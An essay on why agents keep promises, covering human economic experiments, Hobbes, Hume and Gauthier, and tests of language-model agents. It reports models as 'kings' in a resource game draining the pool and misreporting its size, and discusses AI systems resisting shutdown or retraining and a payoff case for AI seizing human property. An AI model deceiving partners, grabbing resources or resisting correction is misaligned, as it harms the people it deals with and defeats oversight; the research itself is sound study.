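The researchers also ran each kind of game with a public good. People started with $10 each, and any money they contributed tripled before the group split it. The possible payoffs were the same as in the pool version, and contributing nothing was equivalent to taking $30 from the pool. In all, 280 people took part in 70 groups.

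In the pool games, groups with a boss earned about as much as groups of equals. Groups with a king earned significantly less, and their other members left less in the pool. Letting the boss see everyone's choices before moving did little harm as long as the boss faced the same limit as everyone else.

Kings took an average of only $0.63 of what others had contributed to the public good. The corresponding figure for the pool was $18.16, but Cox and colleagues counted only what a king took beyond $30, which implies that kings took about $48 in total. The payoff results fit this reading, because groups with a pool earned significantly less than groups with a public good, whereas they would have earned more if kings had taken only $18.

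A king who cared only about money would have taken everything in both games. The king's restraint did not depend on fear of retaliation, since the game ended after the king's move. Cox and colleagues attribute the difference between the games to reciprocity. Contributions to a public good give the king more than he started with, so they look generous. In the pool game, the others can only reduce what is already there.

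### Kings played by language models

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) turned the pool game into SovSim, a simulation with four copies of the same language model. They play for 12 rounds and know how many remain. After each round, what is left in the pool doubles, up to $120. If less than $12 is left, the pool collapses and the game ends. Starting from $120, the group can therefore take $60 each round without shrinking the pool.

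Borah kept the three kinds of group and added a fourth, in which the king first announces the size of the pool. The others see only the announcement. The table shows the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% |
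| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok-4.1 | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **All models** | **95%** | **65%** | **27%** | **13%** |

The words "king" and "peasant" do not seem to explain the collapses. The results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini barely changed when Borah replaced these words with neutral names.

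Most of these kings did not even serve their own interests. Suppose the other three take $12 each, which leaves $84. A king who takes it all gets $28 and ends the game. A king who takes $24 gets $8 plus a $15 share of the remaining $60, and the pool recovers completely, so doing this for 12 rounds earns $276. Models that emptied the pool at once therefore played badly even if they were pursuing only their own reward.

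The models could reason about the rules when Borah asked them directly, but this did not ensure that they would preserve the pool. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount in all 50 test questions, yet its pool collapsed in the first round of every run with a king.

GPT-4o's kings behaved much more like a capable self-interested player. They took about $15 per round through round 11 and about $75 in round 12. In its explanation for the last round, GPT-4o wrote that there was "no need to consider sustainability or regeneration". Its earlier restraint looks instrumental, but it protected the king's future income from the pool more than it prevented retaliation, since the other players had little power to retaliate.

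Borah describes GPT-4o as the model closest to human kings because it took $17.40 in the first round, compared with $18.16 for people. Borah seems to have mistaken the $18.16, which comes from Cox and colleagues, for the total amount people took. If human kings took about $48, GPT-4o took only about a third as much. The people also played a single round, while GPT-4o had eleven more rounds that its first choice could affect.

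Among the six models whose announcements Borah analysed, kings misstated the size of the pool in 108 of 115 rounds, usually by understating it. A low announcement can persuade the others to take less, which leaves more for the king. The instructions encouraged misstatements by telling the king that its announcement did not have to be true, but they also warned the others about this.

Borah found that the pool did not collapse significantly sooner still when kings could misreport (p = 0.34), but the king's share rose and payoffs became less equal. That test covered only six of the eleven models and left out Gemini-3.1-Flash, whose pool survived every run with an ordinary king but collapsed in round 3 or soon after in every run with a king that could misreport.

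Each percentage rests on only five runs, so a difference of 20 points reflects a single run. Borah set the models to choose their most likely answer each time, and several produced identical results in all five runs, so for those models even five overstates the number of independent runs. The players also couldn't talk to one another, punish anyone or leave. Stronger models, or groups with those options, might fare better.

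### Trade between people and AI systems

A promise that depends on the balance of power may matter most between people and AI systems that become more capable than people. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, examines this problem for AI systems whose goals conflict with people's. People have reason to switch such systems off or retrain them, and the systems have reason to resist. This may leave the two sides in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which defecting means attacking the other side.

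Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems legal rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. An AI system could then sell its work and use the earnings to pursue its own goals. Each exchange would be small enough to risk, and a breach would endanger later ones. They argue that merely promising not to harm AI systems would do less to prevent conflict, because it wouldn't create new gains that both sides would lose if they fought.

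Trade raises c in the promise-keeping condition. Suppose AI systems could gain 10 points once by seizing what people own, while trading with people brings them 3 points per round that they couldn't otherwise get. At δ = 0.8, future trade is worth 12 points, so the systems do better by keeping the peace. If they later learn to do more for themselves and trade brings them only 2 points per round, future trade is worth 8 points and they do better by seizing. The main objection to the proposal is that the peace may lapse when one side no longer needs the other.

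Salib and Goldstein appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything. For example, in an hour an AI system might produce 100 units of research or make 100 repairs, while a person might produce 1 unit of research or make 10 repairs. To make ten repairs, the AI system gives up 10 units of research, but the person gives up only 1. Both gain if the AI system buys the ten repairs from the person for any price between 1 and 10 units of research.

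This answers the claim that trade would become worthless, but the objection still holds if trade is worth less than seizure. Here the AI system gains at most 9 units from an hour of the person's work, and it might gain more by taking the land and energy the person uses.

However, a conflict over seizure could destroy much of what the winner hoped to take, which reduces g. AI systems may also rely on courts and property rights to deal with one another, so they could hesitate to weaken those institutions. This hesitation protects people only if the systems can't easily agree to honour contracts among themselves while breaking those with people.

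Even a temporary peace could give people time to make AI systems safer or to keep some leverage. But if both sides knew when they would no longer gain more from trade than from seizure, they would have reason to break the peace before then.

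## Promises kept when breaking them would pay

Agreements may last only while keeping them is beneficial. Thomas Hobbes raised this worry against his own theory in *Leviathan* (1651), through a character he called the Foole. The Foole accepts that people make agreements and that breaking one is unjust, but he asks why anyone should keep an agreement when breaking it would bring more benefit.

Hobbes replied that nobody would knowingly accept such a person into a society, so he could stay in one only through other people's mistakes. Davis (2017), in *Cooperative Capital Contractarianism*, suggests that Hobbes could add that safe opportunities to cheat are rare and that people often misjudge the risk. Neither reply gives a reason to keep a promise when breaking it really is safe.

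David Hume's version of the character, the "sensible knave" of 1751, is harder to answer. He usually keeps his word and breaks it only when the gain is large and the risk small. Hume admitted that he probably couldn't convince such a person by argument. He could only point out that honest people value a clear conscience, and that knaves tend to overreach and get caught.

### Hume on how promising begins

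In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume described two neighbours whose corn ripens on different days. Each needs the other's help with the harvest, but whoever helps first can't be sure the other will return the help. Neither helps, so both lose part of their crop.

Hume thought that people solve this problem by settling on a form of words. Anyone who says "I promise" and then doesn't follow through loses other people's trust, so people first keep promises out of self-interest. Later, they see that everybody benefits from the practice, come to approve morally of those who keep their word, and teach their children to do the same. Someone brought up this way feels bound by a promise even when nobody would find out if they broke it.

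Repetition and reputation can explain how promising begins as a norm that people follow for its benefits. The feeling of being bound by a promise is harder to explain, because a person who has it gives up gains that a knave would take. If conduct spreads according to its payoff, knaves should replace people who feel bound, unless the feeling also benefits those who have it.

### Gauthier's reply to the Foole

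In *Morals by agreement*, the philosopher David Gauthier (1986) argued that a disposition to keep agreements can benefit the agent that has it. He compared two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser always chooses whatever benefits it most. A constrained maximiser keeps agreements with partners it expects to keep theirs, even when it could gain by defecting, and defects against everyone else. It gains less than it could in some of its choices, but others offer it cooperation that they would refuse to a straightforward maximiser.

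This only works if people can tell what others are disposed to do. Gauthier assumed that they often, but not always, can, and called such people "translucent". His model, as Uzan-Milofsky (2006) explains in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, uses two probabilities. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, it mistakes its partner for a cooperator and loses out with probability q.

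Let the payoff for defecting against a cooperator be 1 and the payoff for cooperating with a defector be 0. Mutual cooperation earns u″ and mutual defection earns u′. If a share r of the population consists of constrained maximisers, the average payoffs are

constrained: u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′

straightforward: u′ + rq(1 − u′)

Everyone earns u′ unless a meeting leads to cooperation or exploitation. A constrained maximiser gains u″ − u′ by cooperating with another of its kind and loses u′ when a defector fools it. A straightforward maximiser gains 1 − u′ whenever it fools somebody. Constrained maximisers therefore do better if

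p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′ / [r(u″ − u′)]

On this scale the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the condition simplifies to p/q > 1 + 1/r. In an evenly split population, p has to be more than three times q. The table shows the average payoffs, in the original points, when p is 0.8 and q is 0.2.

| Share of constrained maximisers | Constrained maximisers earn | Straightforward maximisers earn |
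|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 50% | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| 80% | 1.60 | 1.32 |

The turning point is one third. Below it, honest people do worse than knaves, just as a few tit-for-tat players do worse than the constant defectors around them.

Two constrained maximisers can also misread each other, so that one cooperates while the other defects. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) adds such misreadings to Gauthier's model. A simple way to include them is to assume that a constrained maximiser reads any partner correctly with probability s. In the evenly split population, it then does better only if s is above 75%. People may not be that perceptive. In the Diplomacy games with Cicero, they missed most of one another's lies, though they had only text to judge from.

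Franssen mainly objects that the argument may work only for one person joining a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone is choosing a disposition, r depends on what they choose. When everyone else is a straightforward maximiser, nobody gains by becoming a constrained maximiser.

Parfit (2001) pointed out that it would be better still to seem trustworthy and break promises whenever that was to one's advantage. Gauthier answered that people are too translucent to keep up the pretence, meaning that others can partly see their intentions. His answer depends on how well people can hide their intentions, so it gives a skilled liar no reason to be honest.

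The threat of exclusion also doesn't cover every case. Uzan-Milofsky gives the example of athletes who agree not to take steroids. An athlete who suspects a rival of cheating can't exclude him from the race or take steroids against him alone. And if fear of exclusion were the only reason to keep an agreement, Gauthier's answer to the Foole would be much the same as Hobbes's. Uzan-Milofsky therefore reads Gauthier as requiring people to internalise the constraint, so that they no longer calculate each time whether keeping an agreement benefits them.

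Gauthier thought that if a disposition is worth having, each act that follows from it is rational. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* explains, he held that a person who aims to do as well as possible need not choose the best option at every moment. But the same reasoning would apply to threats. A person may benefit from being known for always carrying out threats, but if a threat of mutual destruction fails, carrying it out benefits nobody. Gauthier's model is more convincing as an account of how honest dispositions could survive than as a proof that the Foole is irrational.

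### Emotions that others can see

In *Passions within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank suggested that emotions such as guilt lead people to keep promises they would gain by breaking. Because outward signs of these emotions, such as blushing, are hard to fake, others might be able to recognize people who have them and trust those people.

*Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) uses a game in which such a commitment can pay. Player A can stay out, which leaves both players with $5, or go in. If A goes in, player B can either keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die. If B rolls, A gets $12 unless the die lands on 1, which averages $10.

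A selfish B would keep the $14. If A expects this, A stays out and each gets $5. But if A can see that B would feel too guilty to keep the money, A goes in and B earns $10, twice what B would earn if A knew B was selfish.

Guilt can pay even if A fails to spot some selfish partners. If A spots them with probability d and trusts everyone else, a selfish B earns an average of 14 − 9d dollars. A partner who feels guilt earns more than that when d exceeds 4/9, or about 44%.

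In *The Evolution of Morality*, Akdeniz and van Veelen (2020) argue that games in which players take turns, such as this one and the ultimatum game, are better for studying morality. Researchers who use the prisoner's dilemma ask why people did not evolve to defect, whereas Akdeniz and van Veelen ask why people did not evolve to follow self-interest at each step of a sequential game. They find that the "rationally irrational" behaviour that can evolve in sequential games matches human conduct, including honesty, much better. Van Veelen adds that the puzzle will persist until researchers study other games and take commitment seriously.

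These models explain how people could come to keep promises even when they would gain by breaking them, but only if others can detect this disposition. A computer program could reveal its disposition by letting partners inspect its code, much as some LOLA agents could read each other's parameters. If partners see only its messages, a program that will cheat can send the same reassurances as an honest one.

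### Promises between strangers

In Plato's *Republic*, as Davis recounts, a shepherd finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to kill the king and take over the kingdom. Glaucon, who tells the story, claims that a just man with the ring would behave no better than an unjust one. Experimenters can come close to this invisibility by letting strangers play once and hiding what each one chose.

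Charness and Dufwenberg ran this experiment with students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Even when B rolled the die, A got nothing one time in six, so an A who got nothing could not tell whether B had kept the money or had rolled and been unlucky. In some sessions, one player could send the other a written message before they chose.

| Messages allowed | A went in | B rolled |
|---|---|---|
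| None | 56% | 44% |
| From B to A | 74% | 67% |
| From A to B | 67% | 39% |

When the researchers raised the payoff for staying out from $5 to $7, messages from B still increased the share of Bs who rolled from 25% to 49%. Across both versions, 79% of the Bs who promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of those who could have promised but did not. That gap overstates the effect of promising if Bs who already planned to roll were more likely to promise.

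Charness and Dufwenberg explained the results by guilt aversion, the theory that people dislike falling short of what they believe others expect. In their account, a promise works by raising τ, B's estimate of how likely A thinks B is to roll. B therefore believes that A expects $10τ, and would feel guilt worth 10γτ dollars for keeping the money, where γ is B's sensitivity to guilt. Rolling means giving up $4, so B rolls if 10γτ is greater than 4. With a γ of 0.6, that happens once τ exceeds two thirds.

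The estimates fit the theory. In the $5 version with messages from B, the average estimate was 73% among Bs who rolled and 45% among those who did not. But an honest B might assume that others expect honesty, and then the estimate would follow from the decision instead of causing it.

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the promise from the expectation by switching partners. The 192 students, in Jena, played eight rounds and never met the same person twice. Each round had three steps:

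1. **Talk.** Two students exchanged short messages. In 79% of cases, a student's messages included a promise to roll.
2. **Switch.** The computer made one of them the "dictator", who would decide alone. It gave half of the dictators a new partner and let them read that partner's earlier conversation. The partners did not know whether a switch had taken place.
3. **Choose.** The dictator kept €14 and left the partner nothing, or took €10 and rolled, which gave the partner a five-in-six chance of €12.

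A new partner who had received a promise from someone else expected just as much as the old partner did, so if people keep promises only to avoid disappointing others, the switch should make no difference. The table covers dictators who had promised to roll. The last column gives their estimate, from 0 to 1, of how strongly the partner expected them to roll.

| Partner | Dictator rolled | Estimated expectation |
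|---|---|---|
| The person the dictator had promised | 73% | 0.80 |
| New, with a promise from someone else | 54% | 0.76 |
| New, with no promise | 52% | 0.62 |

Dictators kept their own promises more often than they honoured other people's. This appears to have held in all six sessions, judging by Vanberg's test statistic. When dictators faced a new partner, a promise someone else had made to that partner raised their estimate of what the partner expected but hardly changed what they did.

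Having talked to the partner does not seem to explain the difference, because dictators who had made no promise rolled 52% of the time with the same partner and about as often with a new one. People apparently treated a promise as something they owed to the person who received it. But the promise itself changed about one choice in five, since about half of dictators rolled without having made one, and 27% of those still paired with the person they had promised broke the promise.

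Other experiments support the basic effect. Vanberg found that when partners were not switched, 51% of dictators rolled if they could not communicate and 74% rolled if they could. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a repeat of the original experiment with a double-blind procedure, to test whether people had kept promises because an outsider might judge them. The results did not differ significantly from the original ones.

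The wording does matter, though. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) found that when people could send only a ready-made promise or no message, they behaved much as they did when they could not communicate. Charness and Dufwenberg concluded that the results mainly supported guilt aversion, so why people keep promises remained an open question.

These experiments are good evidence against Glaucon, because many people kept promises to their own disadvantage when nobody could punish them. The experiments cannot show where this disposition came from. The students may have learned it in a life where keeping promises usually benefits the person who keeps them, as Hume's account suggests, or inherited it from ancestors who benefited from keeping theirs.

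### The same test for artificial agents

An experimenter can test artificial agents in the same way, by removing reasons to keep a promise one at a time. After each removal, good conduct could still have another explanation.

| Change | What it removes | Why an agent might still keep its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees the choice | Reputation | It suspects that somebody is watching |
| The agent knows the round is the last | Retaliation | It fails to think about the end of the game |
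| A new partner | Past dealings with that partner | It expects the new partner to retaliate too |
| A new game | The rewards it learned from | The new game resembles the old one |

Some agents fail these tests. Kings played by GPT-4o took the most in the last round, and agents in Clean Up cleaned less when they were anonymous.

The results with new partners are more mixed. Piche and colleagues paired their Advantage Alignment agents with simple programs in the prisoner's dilemma. The agents defected against a program that always defected and cooperated with one that always cooperated, although they could have earned more from the second program by defecting. A knave who knew that his partner would never retaliate would have defected. But the agents could learn that the program wouldn't retaliate only by defecting, so they may have cooperated out of caution.

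Vanberg's partner switch would make a sharper test. An experimenter could let a language model promise to cooperate, then move it to a new partner who had received the same promise from another model. The model should cooperate more with its original partner if it treats a promise as an obligation to that partner, and equally with both if it merely reacts to the word "promise".

### Training on moral rewards

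Agents might also learn to keep promises if researchers rewarded moral conduct directly. Tennant and colleagues did this with language models in the prisoner's dilemma. Their rewards included a utilitarian one, which depended on the players' combined payoff, and a deontological one, which penalized an agent for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated. With the payoffs used here, any penalty above 1 point would make cooperation the better response to such a partner.

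During training, then, the model gains by cooperating. The penalty is gone afterwards, but according to *MoralReason* (2025), the trained behaviour carried over to similar games. *MoralReason* argues that this is weak evidence of a general moral rule, because training was long and the new games closely resembled the original. The training also rewarded only the model's choices, which makes it hard to tell what reasoning led to them. *MoralReason* therefore trains models on moral reasoning as well as on decisions.

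The objection to the transfer tests is strong. A model that has learned to pick the cooperative option in one two-choice game may do the same in another without having learned anything about promises. Keeping a price agreement with a supplier, or admitting a mistake that nobody else could discover, would be better evidence.

A moral agent also has to survive among agents without such training. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites earlier findings that ethical constraints can make language models more cooperative but also easier for self-interested agents to exploit. Tennant and colleagues' deontological reward partly guards against this because it does not penalise an agent for defecting against a partner who has just defected.

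*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes two versions of GPT-4o, each trained on a fairly small set of examples of play. One set was based on pure self-interest, and the other included a moral preference. The training changed the models' behaviour substantially, although their choices did not always fit their stated beliefs about the other player.

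If a few examples can create a moral disposition, later training may remove it just as easily. Training removed the cooperation that Piche and colleagues' models initially showed. A disposition can therefore persist after the reward that produced it is gone, but disappear when the model is trained on a different reward.

### A rule or a habit

A model that passes these tests may have internalised a rule, or it may just have a well-trained habit. On one view, these differ because someone who follows a rule treats it as a reason, applies it to unfamiliar cases and expects others to follow it too, whereas a habit needs only a familiar cue. *A commitment account of norm externalisation* describes how people experience some norms as demands that come from outside and apply to everyone. Gauthier's just person similarly acts from a sense of justice rather than habit.

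The opposing view is that a habit becomes a rule when it is broad and flexible enough. People also acquire their sense of duty through forms of training, such as upbringing and repeated approval. If a model keeps valid promises in unfamiliar situations, drops them when the right party releases it, and objects when others break theirs, it is unclear what more it would need to count as following a rule. On this view, nobody could check from outside whether a machine or another person has an inner sense of obligation, so requiring one sets a standard that can't be tested.

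Both views treat conduct that depends on irrelevant details as a sign of mere habit. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports a possible example from the prisoner's dilemma. When OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B answered without reasoning first, it cooperated 99% of the time if it was shown one past round and 25% if it was shown 80. Google's Gemma-3-12B and two Llama models cooperated almost 100% of the time however much history they were shown.

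GPT-OSS-20B may have been responding to what had happened in those rounds, in which case the extra history was relevant. The other models' steady cooperation does not show that they followed a rule either, because a model that always picked the same option would produce the same figures. To tell the difference, an experimenter would have to vary whether the model had made a promise, and to whom, while keeping the payoffs and history length the same.
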